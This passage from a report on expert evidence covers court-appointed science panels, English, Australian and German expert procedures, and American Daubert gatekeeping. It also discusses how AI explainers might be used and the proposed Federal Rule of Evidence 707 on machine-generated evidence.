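One judge told the researchers that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case". The survey gives this some support, since the disputed issue was decided in line with the expert's advice or testimony in 51 of 58 cases. But judges often appointed experts because the parties' evidence was missing or deadlocked, so a new expert was likely to decide the outcome. In 21 of the 51 cases, the judge said the expert's opinion was not the only important factor, or even the most important. We also can't tell from these figures whether the experts were right.

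Appointments of neutral experts seem to have remained rare. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) still described them as "rarely employed" for economic evidence, although a judge had recently appointed Sidak as one. State courts may differ. Richardson surveyed judges in four states for *State Trial Judge Use of Court Appointed Experts*, and many had appointed experts or were willing to, but the law required some of those appointments.

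### One answer for thousands of cases

Defenders of the national panel argue that it makes little sense to ask thousands of juries the same scientific question. A New York lawyer told Business Insurance that a panel suits disputes in which "tens of thousands of cases go after the same scientific evidence". Two women with the same illness and the same implant should not get different answers because one had a more persuasive expert.

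The panel's report made outcomes more uniform. Pointer thought it had lowered the value of claims for systemic disease in settlement talks, and several courts cited it when they excluded experts who blamed silicone. In one case, a judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the award because no reliable scientific evidence supported it.

The written report had most of this influence, even though the lawyers agreed that juries would rarely be allowed to see it. The video was meant for juries, but technicians were still editing it in March 2001, after most of the cases had settled.

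The main danger of using one panel is that a mistake spreads to every case. Suppose separate juries would each get the scientific question wrong 20% of the time, and a panel has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. Over 27,000 cases, the juries would make about 5,400 mistakes. The panel would make 1,350 on average, with a 95% chance of making none and a 5% chance of making 27,000. If the panel were no more accurate than a jury, it would make as many mistakes on average as the juries, with a 20% chance of getting every case wrong.

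Conflicting verdicts can also alert people that a question is unsettled. A single panel removes that warning, particularly if judges use its report to keep dissenting experts away from juries. The difference between one panel and separate juries is smaller in practice than in this calculation, because juries often hear the same few experts discuss the same studies and so make some of the same mistakes. Pointer's question about legitimate disagreement was a partial safeguard. One panel member wanted a stronger safeguard, with two experts in each field, but that might have doubled the cost.

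Critics also object that whoever sets up the panel decides much of the outcome. The women's lawyers wanted Pointer to control the process and feared that the manufacturers would look for a friendlier judge. Once the panel existed, they complained that it had no pathologist or polymer chemist. They also objected that Pointer had told the members to use their own fields' standards of proof, when a civil claim need only be more likely true than not. Under those standards, a scientist might call a link unproven even if it had a 60% chance of being real, which is high enough that a jury should accept it.

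In this dispute, the choice of panel members probably mattered less than the critics feared, because the Institute of Medicine's committee reached the same conclusion about disease. The standard of proof probably made little difference to Hulka's finding either, since she found no association. Both would matter more in a field where experts are divided or the evidence is suggestive but incomplete.

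### Which costs an AI explainer would avoid

An AI explainer could read the 2,000 documents without delaying other work, and nobody would have to persuade it to serve. A developer could provide a copy for every trial, so each side's lawyers could ask their own questions and nobody would need to edit eight days of video. The largest expense, the experts' lawyers, should also shrink because an AI explainer has no private notes or reputation to protect, although its developer may want lawyers to protect trade secrets. The developer could also save every draft.

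Screening an AI explainer for conflicts of interest would still be difficult. It owns no shares, but its developer may have investors or customers among the parties, and outsiders may need the developer's records to find out. Someone would also have to check who wrote the material it reads, since a consultant's paper could influence it much as the consultant influenced the panel member. People would still have to agree on the question, the relevant fields and the standard of proof. A lower price would not satisfy judges who object on principle to appointing experts.

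High costs confined the national panel to one dispute, but courts could use a cheap AI explainer in thousands of unrelated ones, and a flaw in its reasoning could affect them all. A second AI expert in each field would also cost very little. To be a useful check, it should be trained differently from the first, by developers who did not rely on the same flawed data.

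## Joint, concurrent and court-selected experts in England, Australia and Germany

Judge Pointer's panel cost more than $2 million, far too much for an ordinary lawsuit. English, Australian and German courts control experts in ordinary cases more cheaply. English courts tell experts hired by the parties that they work for the court, and can make the two sides share a single expert. Australian judges question opposing experts together. German courts choose the expert themselves.

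### The English expert's duty to the court

In England and Wales, a party needs the court's permission to use an expert, and has to estimate the cost and name the issues the expert will address. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the part of the Civil Procedure Rules that covers experts, says that the expert's duty to help the court "overrides any obligation" to whoever instructs or pays them. Experts end their reports by stating that they understand this duty and have complied with it. The ministry's *Practice Direction 35*, which supplements the rules, also requires experts to consider facts that count against their opinion and summarise the range of opinion in their field. Anyone who signs a report without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court.

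*Experts and Lawyers Working Better Together* (St John's Chambers, 2019), a talk by a barrister, credits the duty with "a greater degree of neutrality than was once the case". That may be right, but it is the barrister's impression rather than a measurement, and an expert unaware of their own allegiance bias could sign the statement sincerely.

Another rule, which is easier to check, requires the report to give the substance of all material instructions, including spoken ones, so the judge can see whether a lawyer asked a slanted question. However, lawyers normally can't cross-examine the expert about those instructions unless the court has reason to think the summary is inaccurate or incomplete, so the judge depends largely on the expert's account.

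### One expert for both sides

When both sides want expert evidence on the same issue, the court can order them to use a single joint expert. If they can't agree on an expert, the court may pick one from a list they supply or choose another way to select one. Either side may send the expert instructions but must send the other side a copy, and both are liable for the fee.

Judges deciding whether to order a joint expert consider how much is at stake, how complex the issue is, and whether specialists are likely to disagree. One therefore suits the valuation of a damaged car better than a dispute over what caused a rare cancer. The American trial lawyers' objection that whoever picks the expert picks the winner is also weakest in fields where most experts would give the same answer.

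A joint expert is harder to challenge than an opponent's expert. Each side may send written questions only once, within 28 days of receiving the report, and only to clarify it, unless the court or the other side allows more. A party can also pay someone privately to look for mistakes in the joint report. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) treats that person as an adviser, who does not owe the expert's duty to the court unless they later prepare evidence. This helps only parties who can afford a second expert, an expense the joint expert was supposed to save.

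The judge can still disagree with a joint expert. In a 2018 hospital case reported in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 99* (2018), Mr Justice Turner held that the opinion of a joint expert who has not testified "does not automatically trump the evidence of other witnesses".

### The experts' meeting

If each side keeps its own expert, the two exchange reports and the court can order them to meet. Lawyers may attend only if the court orders it or everyone agrees, including the experts. The experts then sign a joint statement listing:

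- the points on which they agree
- the points on which they disagree, with short reasons
- anything that someone could do to settle the remaining disagreements
- any important issues that nobody has raised yet.

The experts don't need their clients' permission to sign. Nobody may tell the court what they said in the meeting unless the parties agree, and the parties can still dispute a point their experts have accepted. An expert can therefore concede something without a lawyer watching and without immediately losing the case for the client.

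Judge David Grant describes the joint statement as "often one of the most valuable documents in the case" in *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), a review by the Civil Justice Council, the public body that monitors civil justice in England and Wales.

But experts can also agree for bad reasons. St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts' Joint Statement* (2019) describes *Jones v Kaney*, in which a psychologist signed a joint statement that did not match her own report. She had not amended the report or explained the apparent change of view, and she later said she had felt pressured to agree. Her client sued her, and in 2011 the UK Supreme Court ended the rule that protected experts from such claims, without deciding whether she had been negligent.

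The practice direction requires experts who significantly change their opinion to explain why in the joint statement. This gives the judge some chance of telling whether an expert heard a good argument or merely gave in. Without an explanation, the judge may trust an agreed point too much, like the students in the maths experiments who assumed that two advisers were both honest because they agreed.

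### Experts who testify together

In a traditional Australian trial, the claimant's expert might testify weeks or months before the defendant's. The Civil Justice Council reports that these delays, along with judges' suspicion of partisan experts, led courts in New South Wales to adopt concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". Oxera's *Using the 'hot tub'*, an account of Australian practice, dates one of the first uses of the method in court to a 1985 insurance case.

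The experts first confer and write a joint report. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Expert Evidence & Expert Witnesses*, asks them to set out where they agree, partly agree or disagree. The court's *Draft Instructions for Expert Conferences* does not allow them to show their drafts to the parties' lawyers, even after the meeting.

England formally adopted concurrent evidence in 2013. Under its practice direction, the experts take the oath together. The judge works through the disputed points one at a time, asking each expert for a view and inviting the other to comment or ask questions. The lawyers then ask their own questions. Finally, the judge may summarise the two positions and ask the experts to confirm or correct the summary. This step is especially useful when the fact-finder has no training in the field, because it can expose a misunderstanding before the decision. Jurors who misunderstand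 an expert usually give no sign of it before the verdict, and even the verdict may not reveal it.

Concurrent evidence can also reveal that the experts don't really disagree. According to Oxera, Australian experts sometimes reached different conclusions only because the lawyers had given them different facts to assume. Nobody had asked them whether they would agree if they assumed the same facts. Suppose one engineer assumes that a lorry weighed 10 tonnes when it crossed a bridge, and another assumes 20. They may still agree about how much weight the bridge could bear. If so, the court only has to find out what the lorry weighed, which it can do without an engineer.

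### What judges, lawyers and experts thought of it

Courts in Manchester began a pilot of concurrent evidence in June 2010. In *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot*, Genn (2012) had only three trials to evaluate, because most of the other cases in which the parties agreed to the procedure settled before trial. She received 16 questionnaires from judges, lawyers and experts, and warned that this was too little evidence for firm conclusions.

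The respondents disagreed most about rigour. In a trial about whether vehicles were fit for purpose, the judge and the claimant's solicitor thought the experts' evidence was tested more rigorously than usual, while both barristers and the defendant's solicitor thought it was tested less rigorously. The barristers' professional attachment to cross-examination may have influenced their view, but they also knew which questions they would have asked.

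An expert in the same trial, who had been testifying for 43 years, liked being able to answer the other expert directly. In an ordinary trial he had to explain a technical point to his side's barrister, who often needed several attempts to put it to the other expert properly. In a boundary dispute over about 10 centimetres, even the losing side's solicitor said that hearing the surveyors together made their evidence easier to compare.

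For its 2016 review, the Civil Justice Council received replies from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts. The table shows how many said concurrent evidence had each benefit.

| Benefit | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the court decide disputed points | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| Improved the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| Saved time at the trial | 100% of those who had used it | 56% | 73% |
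| Saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

There were only 14 replies, so the 83% represents at most ten judges. The Council also aimed its surveys at people with experience of the procedure, so the surveys probably missed many judges who disliked the idea and never tried it.

More importantly, nearly all of these figures are opinions. Neither Genn nor the Council compared judges' decisions with a known right answer, and a judge can find evidence clear and helpful and still reach the wrong conclusion. The time savings are more concrete, though they too are estimates. In one case the experts finished in three days, and the judge thought they would normally have taken five. But the judge has to prepare more before the trial, and a solicitor in the Manchester pilot pointed out that experts charge for whole days even when they finish early. This may be partly why so few people thought the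 parties saved money.

Some lawyers told the Council that judges found it harder to spot a coached expert in a joint discussion than under cross-examination. One expert worried about unevenly matched pairs, in which "one is a shrinking violet and the other is outspoken". Another pointed out that a judge who doesn't yet understand the field may not ask the questions that would clarify it. The lawyers' turn to ask questions at the end partly remedies this, because a lawyer with a good expert can ask a question the judge missed. *Time to empty the tub?* (Locke, 2016), a lawyer's sceptical article about the procedure, discusses a medical negligence case in which the surgeons answered only "a relatively few headline questions" together.

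Based on this evidence, the rule-makers adopted several of the Council's recommendations in 2017. *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* (Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, 2018) describes these recommendations as an attempt to "steer" courts towards greater use of the judge-led form.

### Whether it makes experts less partisan

Supporters hope that experts who sit together and answer to a judge will stop arguing for their clients. In the Council's survey, 44% of the experts said that concurrent evidence made experts more neutral, and 42% said that it did not.

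Judges also tend to avoid the procedure when someone seriously challenges an expert's credibility or independence. One Manchester judge cancelled it for that reason in a case about a disputed signature. The judges who praise concurrent experts as neutral have therefore mostly seen experts whom nobody had seriously accused of bias.

Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in an experiment. Clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluated whether a defendant in a simulated case was criminally responsible. The researchers classed the participants as favouring the prosecution or the defence based on their existing attitudes, then randomly assigned them to testify as ordinary adversarial experts, as concurrent experts or as court appointees. The concurrent experts wrote a joint report before testifying.

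Prosecution experts rated the defendant as much more responsible than defence experts did, by 1.87 standard deviations. The gap between the two sides did not shrink from when they read the evidence to when they testified. Concurrent experts gave nearly the same ratings as ordinary adversarial experts and wrote similar reports.

The researchers call the gap allegiance bias, but it must include views the experts already held, since existing attitudes determined their side. This makes the experiment fairly realistic, because lawyers also choose experts who are likely to agree with them. However, only 48 of the 93 people who began stayed to testify, and a sample that small could have missed a moderate benefit. The experiment also measured the experts' opinions, not how well a judge understood them. Concurrent evidence may still help a judge compare two biased experts, but courts shouldn't count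 on it to reduce their bias.

### German experts and the courts that choose them

In a German civil case, the court selects the expert and sets the question in a formal order. The parties can ask for a supplementary report or a hearing to question the expert, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag, the German parliament. They can also ask the court to remove an expert whom they suspect of bias. In criminal cases, prosecutors often commission the expert during the investigation.

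An expert who writes a wrong report through gross negligence may have to pay for the harm. In January 2015 a court in Saarbrücken held an expert liable for a report that had helped send an innocent man to prison for sexual abuse.

Benedikt Jordan and Ursula Gresser published a survey of German experts in 2014. They searched the web for medical and psychological experts in Bavaria, reached 548 by post and received 252 replies. Of the 131 who said how often courts followed their opinions, 95% answered "often" or "always". The full data are in Jordan's doctoral thesis, *Begutachtungsmedizin in Deutschland am Beispiel Bayern* (2016).

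About half of the experts said they did not learn how their cases ended, so the figure relies on partial knowledge. It also doesn't prove that judges defer too much, since a judge should usually follow a good report. But in a study the thesis cites, Salewski and Stürmer found that most of the psychological reports they examined for family courts fell short of professional standards. If judges follow the substandard reports as readily as those that meet the standards, some of their trust is misplaced.

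Jordan and Gresser also asked court experts whether anyone had ever signalled a "tendency", a hint about the expected result, when they took on work for a court. Of the 219 who answered, 51 said this had happened in isolated cases and three said it happened often, about 25% in total. The share was 45% among psychologists, 28% among psychiatrists, 19% among other doctors and 15% among dentists.

Experts who earned over half of their income from expert reports were more likely to say they had received a hint. Of these 53 experts, 22 (42%) had received one, compared with 32 (18%) of the other 182 who gave their income. Experts who live off this work usually write more reports, so they have had more chances to receive at least one hint. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that courts put pressure on experts who can't afford to refuse.

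The legal scholar Ulrich Eisenberg objected that questionnaires measure opinions better than events, that a web search may produce an unrepresentative sample, and that those who refused to answer may differ from those who replied. Jordan takes these objections seriously and concedes that the survey can't show how far the results generalise. Experts who were angry about the system may also have been keener to reply, because the questionnaires went out while Bavarians were arguing about the case of Gustl Mollath, whose long confinement in psychiatric hospitals had relied on expert reports.

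Jordan points out that an expert who receives a hint may ignore it, but a court can influence the result without giving one, by choosing an expert whose views it already knows. Although court-appointed experts have no client among the parties, they may also fear losing future work if they displease the people who commission them. In 2013 the psychiatrist Hanna Ziegert criticised on television how courts and prosecutors hand out this work. Prosecutors then tried to have her removed from six cases for bias, but the courts rejected all six requests.

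### Who picks, who asks and who can object

The three countries divide control over the expert differently.

| | Who picks the expert | Who frames the question | Who can challenge the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English single joint expert | Both parties, or the court if they can't agree | Both parties, who see each other's instructions | The parties, mainly through written questions |
| Australian concurrent evidence | Each party picks its own | Each party at first, then the experts and the judge | The other expert, the judge and the lawyers |
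| German civil court expert | The court | The court | The parties, through questions, a supplementary report or a claim of bias |

The German arrangement avoids selecting experts for loyalty to one side but gives the court a great deal of control. If the judge's question contains a mistaken assumption, the judge's own expert may answer it as asked, and a party may need to pay another expert to find the mistake. A critic of a reform bill told the Bundestag that judges already regularly consulted the parties about the choice of expert and that doing so would not remove the known problems. The Australian judge Ray Finkelstein nevertheless wants courts to control the appointment of experts. Thomas (2023) reports this proposal in *Which is better* but doubts that official supervision finds the truth more reliably, citing research on French prosecutors who supervised police investigations mostly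 by reviewing files in their offices.

With concurrent evidence, the parties still select experts who favour their side, but a badly framed question is easier to catch because the opposing expert is in the room and understands the subject. The English joint expert is an intermediate case, because both parties help to frame the question but neither has an expert in court who can explain what is wrong with the answer.

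The laboratory disputes over hidden facts suggest that a neutral person should ask questions first, to uncover facts nobody suspects, and that informed opponents should ask questions afterward. Concurrent evidence roughly follows this order.

### A list of disputed points from AI explainers

The Manchester guidelines, which Genn reproduces, call for a more detailed joint statement than usual. Each disagreement gets its own number and heading, followed by each expert's position and reasons, with a reference to the relevant part of the expert's report if the reasons are there. Two AI explainers could write the same kind of list for an evaluator.

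Suppose an AI system finds that a drug reduces hospital admissions, and a second system examines the work. They agree on the number of patients and the statistical method, but disagree about 40 patients who dropped out of the trial. The first system assumes that they stayed well, while the second suspects that many went to hospital elsewhere. The list would include both reasons, references to those patients' records and a test, which is to repeat the calculation as if all 40 had gone to hospital. If the drug still appears to work, the evaluator can set that disagreement aside without deciding which system was right.

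Such lists take human experts a lot of effort. In Mondaq's *Guide to concurrent evidence in New South Wales*, Justice Garling says experts' meetings are "not easy to organise nor are they always cheap", although he thinks they are usually worth it. AI explainers could write a list in minutes and revise it whenever the evaluator asked a new question. The list could also show, for each point, whether they would agree if they accepted the other's assumptions. The evaluator could then write a summary of the dispute, as a judge does in concurrent evidence, and ask both AI explainers to correct it.

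English experts discuss the case in private so that they can concede points freely. A developer could instead save the whole discussion between two AI explainers, so that an evaluator could check whether one changed its answer because of new evidence or because the other kept repeating its claim.

A list of disagreements draws attention away from what the AI explainers agree on, including any mistakes they share. The evaluator should therefore have someone check a random sample of the agreed points against the original data.

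## Judges as gatekeepers, from Daubert to the proposed rule on machine evidence

English, Australian and German courts control who testifies and how, while American federal courts rely more on gatekeeping, in which judges test expert evidence before the jury hears it. Mock jurors often fail to spot flawed science, so gatekeeping could help a great deal if judges are better at spotting it. American rule-makers are now considering whether to apply the same test to the output of AI systems.

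### From Frye to Daubert

In the early 1920s James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, DC, wanted the jury to hear from the psychologist William Marston. Marston had measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him and concluded that he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the appeals court agreed. It required a method to have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" and found that Marston's lie detector had not.

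A judge can apply the *Frye* test without understanding the method, by finding out what the relevant scientists think of it. But the test excludes a sound new method until its field accepts it, and admits a poor one if everyone who practises it believes in it. The result also depends heavily on how the court defines the field. Astrology, for example, would pass if the court counted only the opinions of astrologers. New York and Illinois are among the states that still use the test.

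Federal courts abandoned the general acceptance test in 1993. Two boys with serious limb defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers took for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies and on an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept that kind of reanalysis.

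In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had replaced the *Frye* test. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was reliable and relevant to the case. The Court suggested four factors:

- whether someone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it, usually for publication
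- how often it gives wrong answers, and whether there are standards for using it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

The first factor draws on falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it is wrong. The Court did not intend the factors as a checklist. When the case went back to the appeals court, the families' experts lost again, partly because none had studied the drug independently of the lawsuits.

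### Joiner, Kumho Tire and Rule 702

The Supreme Court extended *Daubert* twice. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed PCBs for his lung cancer. His experts relied on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with huge doses, and the mice had developed a different cancer from his. One of the human studies they cited did not mention PCBs. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. It also told appeals courts to overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion. As a result, two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same method, and both rulings can stand.

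*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) applied gatekeeping to experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and a tyre analyst blamed a manufacturing defect. He looked for four signs that the owner had driven on an underinflated or overloaded tyre. If he found fewer than two, and no other cause, he concluded that the tyre was defective. The tyre was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. The analyst claimed he could interpret subtle wear on it but could not say whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. Nothing showed that other experts used his two-sign rule, and the Court upheld the judge's decision to exclude his testimony.

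Rule 702 of the federal rules now contains the main requirements. The side offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The rule-makers added the words "more likely than not" in 2023. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements for admitting expert testimony as questions of weight. That is, they admitted the expert and left the jury to decide how much the weaknesses mattered. Since the amendment, a judge who doubts that a method is reliable can't simply leave the question to the jury.

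### Firearms comparison under the four factors

A gun leaves microscopic marks on the cartridge cases it ejects. Firearms examiners compare the marks on a case from a crime scene with those on a case from a suspect's gun to decide whether the same gun fired both.

The method does well on the first factor because researchers can give examiners cartridge cases from known guns. In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) sent 218 examiners 15 comparisons each, ten of which involved different guns.

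Peer review is a weaker point. The researchers released their study as a government report and did not publish it in a journal for years, and much of the field's other research has appeared in a journal run by firearms examiners.

The error rate depends on how one counts inconclusive answers, so this factor is harder to apply than it looks. In 2,178 comparisons between different guns, the examiners wrongly declared a match in 22, correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 and called the other 735 inconclusive.

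| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

The last figure is too high as an estimate of false matches, because nobody goes to prison over an inconclusive comparison. But the first may be too low. The examiners knew they were being tested, and some may have answered "inconclusive" where they would have declared a match in a real case.

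An average can also hide large differences between examiners. Five of them made 20 of the 22 false matches. Each examiner made about ten comparisons between different guns, so those five were wrong about 40% of the time and the other 213 about 0.1% of the time. A judge who knows only that the method's error rate is 1% can't tell whether the examiner testifying is wrong closer to 0.1% or 40% of the time.

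Standards for using the method are loose. An examiner may declare a match after finding "sufficient agreement" between the marks, and uses training and experience to decide how much is sufficient.

Whether a method is generally accepted again depends on how the field is defined. Firearms examiners accept the method. But the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers, concluded in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that it fell short of scientific validity because only one properly designed study, by Baldwin and colleagues, had measured its accuracy.

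A judge could reasonably admit this evidence with limits or exclude it. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court allowed an examiner to testify that the marks on bullets were consistent with a particular gun, but not that the gun had fired them.

### How well judges understand the factors

Chief Justice Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the *Daubert* decision, wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by falsifiability, and suspected that some other federal judges would be too.

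*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), a survey of 400 state trial judges across the United States, confirmed his worry. About nine in ten judges supported the gatekeeping role. The researchers asked them how they would use each *Daubert* factor, and assessed whether their answers showed a clear understanding. About 70% understood peer review and about 80% general acceptance, but only about 5% understood falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates.

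The interviews probably make judges look somewhat worse than they are in court. A judge who can't define falsifiability in an interview may still see the problem when a lawyer points out in a brief that nobody has tested the expert's theory. But the two factors the judges understood best were the ones that let them rely on other people's opinions, so a judge who applies *Daubert* may in practice be applying something close to *Frye*.

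In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested judges' decisions by sending 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff wanted a psychologist to testify. In one version the psychologist's study was sound. In the others it lacked a control group, had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or used research staff who knew what result to expect. Some judges read that the study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and others that it had not.

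The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed studies as the sound one, and whether a study had been published made no clear difference. Judges with some scientific training did somewhat better. The researchers didn't give the judges lawyers' arguments about the study, which a real judge would normally have. Those arguments may help less than one would expect, because Kovera's research found that lawyers rarely planned to ask about flaws in a study's design.

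In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) studied whether a state's legal test for expert evidence affects lawyers' behaviour. Defendants in many American lawsuits can move a case from state to federal court, and they should do so more often if the federal court is stricter about the other side's experts. Cheng and Yoon found no sign that a state's choice of test affected how often defendants did this. *Daubert* may have made judges in general more suspicious of experts, whichever test their own court uses, which would be closer to blanket scepticism than to sensitivity.

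### Forensic methods that courts kept admitting

After *Daubert*, judges mostly kept admitting long-established forensic methods whose accuracy nobody had measured, although the ruling as the Supreme Court described it should have led them to exclude some of these methods. Groscup, Penrod and colleagues (2002) examined nearly 700 criminal appeals for *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony in State and Federal Criminal Cases*, and found that courts admitted expert evidence about as often after the decision as before it.

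*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 National Research Council report, concluded that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person with a high degree of certainty. Bite-mark comparison was among the weakest methods. Certified examiners often can't agree whether an injury is a human bite, yet courts kept admitting their testimony, usually because earlier courts had. Keith Harward spent 33 years in prison in Virginia after forensic dentists linked his teeth to a bite on a victim, until DNA evidence cleared him in 2016.

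In 2015 the FBI announced, after reviewing old testimony by its own hair examiners, that they had made scientifically unsupported statements in 257 of the 268 reviewed trials in which they had testified against the defendant. Neither judges nor defence lawyers had stopped them from making these statements. The defendants were not necessarily innocent, since there was often other evidence.

Prosecutors seem to fare better than defendants. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, found 67 federal appeals in which defendants challenged the government's experts, and the government won all but six. In 54 other appeals, defendants argued that the judge had wrongly excluded their own expert, and they lost 44. These results are less lopsided than they look, because appeals courts mostly leave such rulings alone, upholding the trial judge in 91% of the first group and 81% of the second.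 The figures are better evidence that appeals courts are unlikely to correct a trial judge's mistake, whether the judge wrongly admitted an expert or wrongly excluded one.

A fingerprint case shows how hard it is for a judge to exclude a familiar method. In January 2002 Judge Louis Pollak of Philadelphia ruled that fingerprint examiners could describe similarities between two prints but could not declare a match, partly because nobody had properly measured how often they were wrong. He reversed himself in March. Nine years later, *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported a test of 169 examiners. They declared a false match in about 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints and missed 7.5% of true matches.

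Courts had admitted fingerprint and bite-mark comparison for decades on much the same grounds, but only fingerprint comparison turned out to be fairly accurate. A judge could have learned this from tests with known answers, but not from the methods' long acceptance in court.

### What experts stop offering

Defenders of gatekeeping say that its main benefit comes before any ruling, because expecting a hearing on an expert's methods leads lawyers to look for better experts and experts to work more carefully.

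Dixon and Gill (2001) found some support for this in *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases Since the Daubert Decision*, a RAND Corporation study of 399 federal court opinions from 1980 to 1999. The share of challenged evidence that judges found unreliable rose after *Daubert* and began to fall around 1997. Dixon and Gill suggest the two sides had adapted to the stricter standard. If lawyers had stopped offering their weakest experts, judges would have had less to exclude. But the share would also have fallen if opponents had begun to challenge good experts as well as bad ones, and researchers can't tell from court opinions which happened.

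The history of DNA evidence is more persuasive. In *People v. Castro*, a 1989 New York murder case, experts from both sides met without the lawyers and agreed that a laboratory's DNA match was unreliable. The judge excluded the match. The embarrassment helped push laboratories and the FBI to adopt common standards, and scientists now judge other forensic methods against DNA analysis.

This kind of deterrence depends on judges being able to tell good work from bad. If judges exclude 40% of experts regardless of whether their research is sound, a careful expert is no more likely to be heard than a careless one. The rule then makes testifying less attractive without giving experts a reason to be careful. Kovera and McAuliff's judges could not reliably tell sound research from flawed, but the judge in *Castro* could because he had a joint statement from the experts themselves.

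Gatekeeping also does harm when a judge excludes sound research, because the jury never hears it and someone with a good claim may lose without a trial. If the judge instead admits a flawed expert, jurors can still reject the testimony.

### Machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. If an expert uses an AI system to form an opinion, the judge can examine the system along with the rest of the expert's method. A party might instead call a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, gives the example of a facial-recognition match offered by someone who merely "pressed the button". Such a witness offers no expert opinion, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

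The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Its main sentence, reproduced in Zierman's *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The judge could admit that evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702.

The committee had been working on AI evidence since October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*. In May 2025 it voted to publish the draft. The National Law Review reported that the Justice Department's representative cast the only dissenting vote, arguing that Rule 702 already covers machine output. The draft was published in August 2025. By its May 2026 meeting, the committee had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments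 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

Many of the comments concerned the word "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that the word literally covers any computer printout. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a similar objection from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. The association feared that judges would have to hold hearings on location data and surveillance footage, which courts now admit routinely. It is unusual for the two groups to agree, since the foundation usually wants stricter rules for experts and the association wants looser ones.

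Others told the committee that the rule would do too little. It would apply only when a party admits that a machine produced the evidence, so it would not help with deepfakes. Some expected it to require expensive technical experts, which would hurt the party with less money.

Commenters also disagreed about whether to act now. Some thought there was no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Criminal defence lawyers were cautious, although their clients would seem to have the most to gain. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) asked the committee to pause and consider the effects on "life and liberty".

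The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the proposed rule would let in more unreliable testimony. That could happen if lawyers took the rule as an invitation to submit a printout instead of calling an expert, who must answer questions. The committee said in its note to the draft that it did not intend to encourage this.

At a January hearing, one witness supported a proposal that the new rule be "custom-made for its purpose" instead of borrowing requirements designed for people (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The proposal has some appeal, because it is not obvious what it means for a machine to apply its methods reliably "to the facts of the case". But an AI result would then face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did, and lawyers would choose the easier one.

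### The redraft and the delay

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead with the proposed rule for now, and reported this to its parent committee in June. It had a new draft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires the party offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice. The draft uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition may not settle the argument over how broad the rule is, since a satellite navigation system also recommends routes.

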